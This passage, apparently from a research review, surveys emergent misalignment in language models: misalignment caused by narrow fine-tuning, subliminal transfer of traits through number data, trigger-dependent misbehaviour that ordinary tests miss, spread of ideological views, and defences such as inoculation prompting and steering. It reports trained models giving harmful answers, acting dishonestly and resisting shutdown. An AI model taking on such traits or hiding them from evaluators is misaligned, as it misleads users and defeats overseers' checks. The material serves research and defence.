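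Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a dataset of number sequences, which contained no advice or code. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue number sequences, and trained models on the 14,927 resulting sequences with that instruction removed. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers to the eight questions, whereas models trained on numbers from an ordinary or explicitly helpful GPT-4o almost never did.

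The models may have become misaligned only partly because they picked up on the meaning of the numbers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* repeated the experiment with a different misaligned model as the source and filtered out 34 numbers with negative associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it, so a person reading the filtered data would have no reason to suspect a problem.

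### Test format and the rate of misalignment

Emergent misalignment appears on topics far from the training data, but it weakens as the prompt's format becomes less like that of the training data. In the number experiment, Betley and colleagues asked the eight questions in their original form, which looked nothing like the training prompts, and in two versions with added instructions that limited the form of the answer. Misalignment was strongest in the version whose structure most closely matched the training data. GPT-4o before fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in any version, so the format alone did not cause the misalignment.

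The same thing happened with GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. Adding "Answer with a JSON" to the system prompt, or asking for answers as Python strings, significantly raised its rate of misaligned answers. The Python format raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked plain questions. An evaluator who tests such a model only in ordinary chat could conclude that the training had done no harm outside coding. Fine-tuning can also produce models that are misaligned only when a particular trigger appears in the user's message.

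The researchers also tested a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it answered every question with code, so the researchers rephrased the questions as parts of a small web application. With this format, the model gave misaligned answers at a high rate, but a base model fine-tuned on secure code did not. Emergent misalignment therefore does not require fine-tuning to undo earlier safety training.

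The base model's rate was even higher than the corresponding assistant model's, but this comparison is less certain because, when every answer is code, it is hard to separate a harmful attitude from the insecure coding the model was trained to do. One answer was a line of web code that would display the message "join my cult", which fits both descriptions.

### Weird generalisation

Training on harmless data can change a model's behaviour broadly. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe an earlier experiment by Betley and others in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were in the 19th century. Results like this are known as weird generalisation. A model could learn the old names without changing its answers about anything else, but the same data also fits a broader rule, which is to answer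 as a 19th-century writer would.

In a related case, a model is fine-tuned on data that pairs numbers with cities. For example, a request for a place related to the number 91 gets the answer "Danzig", the German name for the Polish city of Gdańsk. The data contains no nationalist text, but the trained model brings up German nationalism and the history of the imperial and Nazi periods. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced this result in Qwen3-14B.

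Researchers constructed most such examples by hand, so they might be rare. Ye and colleagues therefore automated the search. They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm, and looked for ordinary-seeming datasets that would make a small model show one of them. A typical dataset had about 150 prompts with answers. The search found 6,575 datasets, many of which also affected models of other families and sizes.

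This collection shows that many innocuous-looking datasets have such effects, but not how often a developer would come across one by chance, because the datasets were found by deliberately searching for them. Some of the 6,575 effects could also be quite small, since a dataset only had to raise the behaviour above the 95% confidence interval of the untrained model's rate and produce it in at least three test answers.

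### Ideological generalisation

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, using a separate copy of the model for each set of answers. The answers were all in dry academic prose, and the researchers used keyword filters and manual review to exclude other subjects. They call the resulting spread of views beyond economics "ideological generalisation".

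One of their two measures is breadth, the range of subjects absent from training on which the model's views shift. A judge model scores the ideological lean of repeated answers to a prompt $x$, and the shift is the change in the average score:

$$\text{shift}_k(x)=\text{lean}_k^{\text{after}}(x)-\text{lean}_k^{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $k$ is a dimension such as social values or cultural taste, and "before" and "after" mean before and after fine-tuning. A negative shift is to the right and a positive one is to the left. The researchers average the shift over all the prompts in a category, such as criminal justice, and count the category if the average differs significantly from zero.

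Right-leaning training moved answers in most categories to the right, and left-leaning training moved them to the left. The largest shifts were on ideological subjects, but answers about holidays and food also changed. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. Drift alone would not push the two models in opposite directions, so the slant of the training answers must account for much of the change. It may not account for all of it. Training on balanced answers also left the model to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so the balanced model is a better baseline than the original for measuring the effect of slant.

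The effect also appeared with data a company might plausibly use. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models on practical business questions about topics like pricing and revenue forecasts, and on workplace advice in the style of a human-resources consultant.

| Model | Training answers | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
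| GPT-4.1 | Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.09 |

Fine-tuning on 50 examples of workplace advice shifted GPT-4.1's behaviour almost as far as fine-tuning on 200 left-leaning economics answers did. Gemma-3 shifted in the expected directions but by much less, so the GPT-4.1 figures are not a reliable guide to other models.

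The tone of the training answers mattered as well as their content. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in the style of a typical chat assistant without changing their points, the shift became weaker. In another experiment, they trained a model on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. Its answers became more credulous about health (a rise of 0.49) and even about the weather (0.42). But its score on control questions also rose, by 0.27, so part of the effect may be a general change of voice.

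The other measure, amplification, is the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the shift produced by few-shot prompting, which puts examples in the prompt without changing the weights. To measure the second shift, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from the training set and tested it on the same prompts.

On new economics questions, prompting with five examples recovered most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, fine-tuning shifted the answers further than prompting did, and prompting with right-leaning examples had little effect on most of them. The comparison is uneven, since the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples four times each. Still, five examples were enough to change the prompted model's economics answers, so having fewer examples does not obviously explain the difference on other subjects.

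A judge model could be politically biased, so the researchers also used tests without one. Forced choices between two answers showed the same pattern across categories. On OpinionsQA, an existing political benchmark, the score fell from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to +0.07 after left-leaning training. These changes are in the expected directions but small.

Some of the spread may be superficial. Models trained on politically right-leaning answers also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, while models trained on left-leaning answers preferred left and anticlockwise. Political belief seems an unlikely explanation for these preferences. Training that favoured the political meaning of "right" seems to have favoured the directional meaning too.

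### Narrow fine-tuning as a proxy

These experiments may be weak evidence about ordinary post-training, because companies train their assistants on varied mixtures of conversations and tasks, not on 6,000 examples of flawed code. Training on a varied mixture penalises strange behaviour on many subjects, while a narrow dataset leaves the model's behaviour on nearly all subjects unconstrained. If every example concerns the same thing, the model can also lower its loss by favouring that thing whatever the prompt.

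Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found evidence of such a constant lean. They ran unrelated web text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning and compared the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. Even on the first few words, the average difference contained information about the training data. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice then responded to a request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks.

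The traces were strong enough for another AI system to identify the training. The researchers studied 33 narrowly trained models, including six with emergent misalignment. A GPT-5 agent given the activation differences and allowed to ask five questions identified the broad aim of the training 91% of the time. Without the differences, it did so only 39% of the time, even with 50 questions. Broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training left minimal traces or none.

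Narrowly trained models also behave less consistently than released ones. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times, choosing questions where ambiguity or indifference could not explain contradictory answers. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but fine-tuned research models often did, including on AI safety. An extreme view expressed by a narrowly trained model may therefore not be stable.

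Mixing in unrelated data is a natural remedy. Minder and colleagues added pretraining text to the training data of models that had learned false facts. Even one pretraining text for every ten training documents reduced the traces significantly, and two texts per document mostly removed them. However, the belief in the false facts also weakened in Llama 3.2 1B. The main mixing experiments used small models with false facts, so they do not show that mixing would remove emergent misalignment.

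Wang and others, cited by Betley and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. They mixed insecure code with benign examples and found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. This suggests that a modest amount of bad code in a large, varied dataset would be unlikely to have the same effect.

Ideological generalisation was harder to dilute, at least in the left-leaning direction. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general assistant data and trained the models again. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten ideological categories, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two. Even this equal mixture is far narrower than a typical company's post-training data.

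Released models give some evidence that ordinary post-training can cause related problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched several frontier models for behaviours that appeared in the wrong context, such as misplaced refusals and rebuttals. It found repeatable failures in all of them, and rewording the prompts reduced the failure rates only slightly. These failures are trained habits appearing in the wrong context rather than a broad change in character, so they only partly support the claim that narrow training changes behaviour broadly. Ye and colleagues describe a closer parallel. Anthropic found, only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that training on a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest.

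The objection is also weaker where people do fine-tune models narrowly. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data, and Graham and colleagues based their training on its published recommendations. Their experiment closely resembles what a company does when it trains a model on 50 answers about workplace policy. The objection is strongest when someone uses such results to predict the behaviour of a model trained on a frontier developer's full training mixture.

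### Broad but partial changes

In each case, the training examples share a feature that fits a much wider pattern. Nearly every coding answer contains a flaw that the user isn't told about, every bird name is out of date, and the economics answers all lean the same way. These shared features don't explain why a model would adopt the wider pattern instead of learning only the narrow task.

A model that adopts the wider pattern rarely shows it in every answer. In the original insecure-code experiment, 80% of answers to the eight questions were still not misaligned. The 20-point rise in misaligned answers was about a quarter of the roughly 80-point rise in insecure code. This ratio is only loosely comparable to the transfer ratio defined earlier, because it compares misaligned answers with insecure code.

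Graham and colleagues tested the models with eight open questions that asked for opinions of various groups of people. The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and one trained on conservative-sounding opinions about music did so 51% of the time. The rate was highest, at 69%, for a model trained on false, pseudoscientific food-safety advice. The training also lowered that model's score on a mathematics test by 16 percentage points.

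A model can give extreme answers without having adopted a consistent ideology. The right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on those designed to draw out extreme left-wing views. A firmly right-wing outlook should not make a model more willing to express hard-left views, so fine-tuning had probably also weakened its general resistance to leading questions.

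The spread also varies between traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to show an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character in one subject, then tested them in others, including health and car maintenance. All three characters appeared in the new subjects, but the evil one was much weaker than the other two.

Partial spread is easy to miss in testing. If a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, about 11% of tests that sample ten independent answers will contain no harmful ones.

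## Why a model learns the broad rule instead of the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its data perfectly by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving well everywhere else. Often it behaves badly on other subjects too. One explanation is that training can reach this broad rule with a smaller change to the weights. Another is that the model has already learned many characters in pretraining, and harmful answers fit a harmful character better than a good one who gives bad advice only about medicine. Researchers have tested both explanations by intervening in training and checking whether the model still learns the broad rule.

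### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and others (2026) tried to build a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, and found it surprisingly hard. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not produce this narrow model. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. General misalignment disappeared when the share fell to about one part in twelve, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

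What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)\ \text{on other subjects}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical answers. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's and is zero when they are identical. The researchers computed it on questions and answers from subjects such as finance, written to parallel the medical ones. With this penalty, they trained models that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network can therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training does not produce it.

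With a weak penalty, some models showed no general misalignment, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change to the weights. These models had learned the broad rule, and the penalty had only kept its effect too small to show in their answers.

The penalty's effect also depends on which prompts it covers. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) computes it on the fine-tuning data itself, where it limits the trained behaviour as well as its spread. In Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice, the penalty reduced general misalignment from 20% to 2%, but it also reduced bad advice on medical questions from 52% to 36%. On a capability test that swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators, the model trained with the penalty learned nothing, while one trained without it reached 30% or more.

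### Efficiency and stability

Having both kinds of model allowed Soligo and Turner's group to compare them. They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the weights. To measure this, they took the learned change $\Delta$, multiplied it by a range of factors $c$, and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size:

$$\text{loss at size } \lVert c\Delta\rVert \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta_0+c\Delta)$$

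The comparison covered two sizes of LoRA adapter and a steering vector, which is a single learned list of numbers added to the activations at one layer. In all three, the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, even when each was scaled to its best size. The general solution's best size was also typically smaller.

Stability is how well a solution survives disturbance. The researchers mixed random noise into each learned vector or matrix $w$:

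$$w'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,w+\varepsilon\,u$$

Here $u$ is noise at right angles to $w$, and $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). If $u$ is as large as $w$, the total size stays the same, so any rise in loss comes from the change of direction. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level. In another test, a narrow model was trained further on the medical data with the KL penalty removed, and it went back to the general solution.

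The comparison of losses is a little unfair because the narrow model had to meet an extra requirement, which might make it fit the medical data less well. The last test is more persuasive because it starts from a working narrow solution and shows that training on the medical data alone moves the model away from it.

The general solution also changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one did, on both medical and general questions. Moving the weights a fairly small distance towards the general solution has a large effect, so gradient descent progresses quickly in that direction. Kaczér and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment.

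### The cost of an extra condition

The narrow rule fits the training data worse than the broad one, even though every question in that data is medical. This may be because, unlike "give bad advice", the rule "give bad advice if the question is medical" requires the model to judge the topic first, and it will sometimes judge wrongly or with less than full confidence.

Those misses add heavily to the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model following the broad rule gives every bad reference answer a probability of 0.90. A model following the narrow rule gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on the 97 questions in every hundred that it recognises as medical and 0.01 on the three it misses. The narrow model has a higher average probability, 0.92 against 0.90, but also a higher average loss, 0.19 against 0.11, because the loss on each miss is 4.6.

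Language models are good at recognising medical questions, so a miss rate of 3% may be too high, but the argument does not depend on outright misses. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a narrow model that is only fairly sure it is medical should put slightly less probability on the bad answer. The broad rule does not cause this reduction on any question. If this is right, narrow models should be least confident in their bad answers on the questions that seem least medical. Comparing the two losses does not test this prediction directly.

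The narrow rule is more complex because it needs an extra condition, but that doesn't explain why bad medical advice and praise for dictators fall under the same broad rule. "Give bad advice" is a simple rule only for a model that already represents harmfulness as one thing.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that such a broad concept comes from learning to predict text by and about many people, which requires a model to learn how different kinds of people speak and act. They call these learned characters personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a chat. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

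In a strict version of the idea, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating over possible characters $h$:

$$P(h\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h)$$

Each character starts with the weight that earlier training gave it, and gains weight if it would probably have given answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The numbers below are invented, for a training example in which the answer is flawed code that the user did not ask for.

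| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing such code | Weight after one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 99% | 0.1% | 17% | 0.04% |
| Saboteur | 0.99% | 50% | 83% | 99% |
| Careful, except in code | 0.01% | 50% | 0.8% | 1% |

The last two characters predict the training data equally well, so more such examples don't change the ratio between them. The saboteur remains more likely because it was the more familiar character to begin with. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the weights would hardly change. This matches the experiment in which training on insecure code that users had requested did not make models broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

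Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong. The looser version still leads to predictions that don't follow from the efficiency of a solution. Training a model to use old bird names should also lead it to express 19th-century opinions, because the same sort of person would do both. Training it on plain statements about the Assistant should change its behaviour even without examples of that behaviour. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

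The account also predicts that broad changes will rely on representations formed in pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other, and they could use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned. Turning it up or down made misaligned behaviour more or less common. In pretraining documents, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

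Other work cited by Marks and colleagues also supports the theory. Chen and others found directions in the activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and both training data and prompts could move a model along them. Lu and others found an "Assistant axis" that exists even before a model is trained as an assistant, and at that stage the axis seems to represent helpful, professional people. However, this evidence may make the theory look stronger than it is, because current tools might find features inherited from pretraining more easily than features that later training creates.

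The behavioural evidence is less clear. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Few human characters would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character and did it badly. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain inhuman behaviour as a poor portrayal is hard to refute from behaviour alone.

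They do not claim that personas explain everything. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it preferred and a request to plan a mass poisoning. It wrote that the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the poisoning request 1% of the time. The model before post-training showed no such bias across variants of the test, so a trained preference had influenced text outside the Assistant's own lines. Hunter and colleagues found that spillover depends partly on whether fine-tuning or prompting raised the trait, which also counts against a strong persona account.

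### Removing or adding a direction during training

If broad misalignment depends on a particular direction in the activations, blocking that direction during training should stop the spread and leave the narrow task intact. Concept ablation fine-tuning does this. Casademunt, Juang and others introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). A researcher first finds directions that represent unwanted concepts, then removes them from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ while the model trains:

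$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-VV^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

The columns of $V$ are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Removing the unwanted direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so training cannot lower the loss by using the removed component at that point in the model.

The paper applied the method to three tasks. On emergent misalignment, the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without worsening performance on the kind of data used in training. The other two were multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue also fitted the training answers, and the method steered models away from the unintended rule. Because the training data stayed the same, the tenfold reduction is good evidence that the removed directions help cause misalignment to spread, but it does not show that they represent a whole character.

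Preventive steering, which Chen and others proposed, does the reverse. It adds an unwanted direction during training and takes it away afterwards:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\mathbf{e}$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}$ is the average difference between a model's activations when it answers under an "evil" system prompt and under a helpful one, and $\alpha$ is the strength with which the vector is added. The added vector already pushes the model towards harmful answers, so the weights don't have to change as much in that direction.

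Kaczér and colleagues compared this with other defences on four sets of harmful examples. Each cell below gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions on the trained subject.

| Training data | No defence | Preventive steering | Inoculation prompt | 5% selected benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.9 / 53.2 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
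| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

These results come from single runs on Qwen2.5-7B, so small differences mean little. Steering nearly removed general misalignment on all four sets, which is consistent with a persona account, but its effect on the trained subject varied. The model wrote insecure code as often as before but gave far less bad legal advice. Harmful legal advice seems to depend on the same direction as general malice, while insecure code can be learned largely without it. Steering can also interfere with learning. In a reasoning test, a smaller model reached 91% accuracy after RL on school mathematics, but only 38% with the evil vector added at the same strength.

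The last column is at odds with Soligo and Turner's failure to isolate bad medical advice by mixing in good advice. Kaczér and colleagues chose their benign examples differently, selecting ordinary answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. Training on each of these examples penalises the broad rule directly, so a small number may have a large effect. The models and tests also differed, and general misalignment in the medical case fell to 1.5%, not zero.

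### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short system prompt to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave it out when they test the model. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and it then used both on unrelated prompts. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated prompts in English, still often in capitals.

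Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on exploiting flawed tests, and on unpopular artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in every case, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour when the instruction was removed. It is strange that this instruction helps even when the training data only expresses unpopular tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats even these answers as signs of ill intent, and that the instruction accounts for those signs.

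Their explanation fits the gradient formula given earlier, in which an example changes the weights less if the model already tends to show the trait. The added instruction makes the trait likely from the start, so training pushes the model much less towards showing it by default.

The prompt's wording matters, as this explanation predicts. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that left this out did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish, and afterwards "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. Teaching a model that Alice writes in capitals had a weaker effect, for unclear reasons.

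*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and others that prompts that draw out a trait more strongly inoculate against it better. It also reports that inoculation prompts often fail to draw out harmful behaviour at all, possibly because the original model refuses. That may be why inoculation was much weaker than steering in the table above.

Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting arises because the model ties its new behaviour to the training prompt, whatever the prompt means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, showed that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Wanted traits can weaken along with unwanted ones. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next sometimes restored the wanted traits, but it often allowed the unwanted ones to appear.

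The meaning of an inoculation prompt still contributes to its effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and strong inoculation reduced their emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the models had simply learned to misbehave only when that prompt was present, restoring it should have removed the protection.

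Inoculation can also suppress a bad habit without teaching a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on false claims about greatest common divisors. A good answer rejects the claim and gives the right number, which inoculated models rarely did.

### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar contexts

A model can also learn the broad rule but apply it only when a condition is met. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used prompts resembling the training data to test models that seemed to have been protected or repaired.

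They first mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. With this prompt, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even though only 20% of the data was insecure code. The answers covered the usual range of harmful subjects, so a narrow condition triggered broad misalignment.

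The condition for misaligned answers can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats, which left little misalignment. The misalignment rate under the Python prompt was about ten times the rate on the plain questions, but still only 0.41%. The result mostly supports the finding by Wang and colleagues that a few hundred benign examples restore alignment, though restoration may be incomplete on prompts that resemble the original training data.

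A similar caution applies to the control in which users asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on that data almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions, but it did so 7.1% of the time when each question came inside a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

Inoculated models had the least predictable triggers. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, hidden among ordinary examples, with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with some prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt,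 and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and with a second inoculation prompt, only very similar wording triggered the behaviour.

Such triggers were weaker when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included written reasoning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false trivia answers, with a prompt that asked for them. When that prompt was present at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to the general questions 22% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning cut the rate from 18% to 3%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning removed cut it to 6%, so the explanation in the reasoning can account for only part of the improvement.

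These differences matter because developers use inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites risk reports in which Anthropic describes using it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. MacDiarmid and others, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in RL at Anthropic. In that training, the model reasons before writing its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues only imitated those two features in supervised fine-tuning, so their trigger rates may not apply to RL. A possible refinement, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is to keep a small set of clean examples under ordinary prompts to show the model how to behave when nobody asks for the bad trait.

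### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The efficiency and persona accounts both assume that the model had a broad concept of harmful behaviour before fine-tuning. The persona account explains why pretraining would create this concept, and the efficiency account explains why gradient descent would use it instead of building a special case. The steering and ablation experiments support combining the two accounts, since interfering with a few directions reduces the broad behaviour much more reliably than the narrow one.

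The efficiency and persona accounts differ over which behaviours should spread. The efficiency account covers any behaviour that is easy to produce everywhere, including behaviours that reveal little about character. For example, writing in capitals spread from mathematics to general chat, and training on right-leaning answers led to a preference for turning right at a fork. The persona account explains little about the fork result. It better explains experiments in which the answers stay the same but the request changes, such as when the user asks for insecure code for a class. Efficiency alone gives no reason to expect the changed request to make a difference, unless one also measures how much each version of the data changes the weights.

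Results from training with a fixed system prompt are a problem for both the simplicity and persona accounts. An arbitrary prompt that accompanies every example can be enough to confine a behaviour to that prompt, even though nothing in the data requires the restriction and the unconditional rule should be easier to learn. The persona account struggles to explain why an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brings out Hitler. Gradient overlap offers a simple explanation of both results. Training on prompts that all contain certain words may most affect other prompts with those words, whatever the words mean. None of these experiments measured the overlap, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

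Several results remain unexplained. Inoculated models that differed only in random seed gave the name Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time under one playful prompt. On some questions, conditional misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose, and repeated runs ruled out noise as the reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o responded very differently to the same classroom data. The explanations describe which rule training tends to favour, but cannot yet predict how often a particular model will follow it on a particular prompt.

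## Prompt diversity: what varied training prompts change

When every training example contains the same system prompt, a model may show the trained behaviour only when that prompt is present. It can also learn to ignore the repeated text, so that it keeps following the old instructions after a user gives it new ones. Varying the prompts lets training penalise both mistakes, which it doesn't do when the text never changes. Most of the controlled evidence comes from puzzles, where it is easy to check whether a model followed an instruction, but a few experiments concern dispositions.

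### The fixed-prompt shortcut

In the card game General Points, a model receives four cards and must combine their values, using each card once, into a formula that equals 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth, such as 10 for each jack, queen and king. If every training prompt has this rule, the model can learn either "use the values in the prompt" or "face cards are worth 10", since both give the same answers during training.

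Each prompt consists of an instruction $c$ and the cards $u$. The training loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid c,u)$, and $c$ is the same in every training example. A model whose answers depend only on $u$ can therefore reach the same loss as one that also uses $c$.

If the training prompts use $m$ different sets of face-card values equally often, a model that always assumes one set is right on only about $1/m$ of hands with a face card. About two-thirds of random four-card hands have one, so with five sets the model's accuracy would be at most about 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5), or 47%.

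A model that ignores the instruction also cannot eliminate the penalty by spreading probability across several answers. If the $m$ sets require $m$ different answers, the lowest average penalty it can reach is $\log m$, which is 0 for one set, 0.69 for two and 1.61 for five. A model that uses the instruction can bring its penalty close to zero.

The sets of values need to be reasonably balanced. If one set appears in 90% of the relevant examples and another in 10%, the lowest penalty for ignoring the instruction is 0.33, less than half its value with an even split. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared datasets with 10% and 90% spurious correlation, meaning a misleading link between an incidental feature and the answer. It tested SFT and two preference-learning methods on mathematics, constrained instructions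 and questions about documents. Models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation, and no method was best on every task.

A chat model can usually follow a new instruction before fine-tuning, and gradient overlap may explain why it can lose this ability afterwards. If every training answer uses the same few words, each training step makes those words more likely. A prompt with a new instruction shares nearly all its text with the training prompts, so much of this increase should carry over to it. When the answer words vary, the updates towards particular words partly cancel out, and the examples have only the use of the instruction in common.

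### Whether supervised fine-tuning memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT with RL on the card game General Points and on V-IRL, a navigation task with real street scenes. They took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through some SFT and trained it further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. In training, the card prompts always gave face cards a value of 10, and the navigation prompts always used compass directions. At test time, the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, and the directions were relative, such as "left" and "slightly right". They also varied the visual input, training on black suits and testing on red ones, and training on New York streets and testing on other cities.

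| Change at test time | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, scenes given as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
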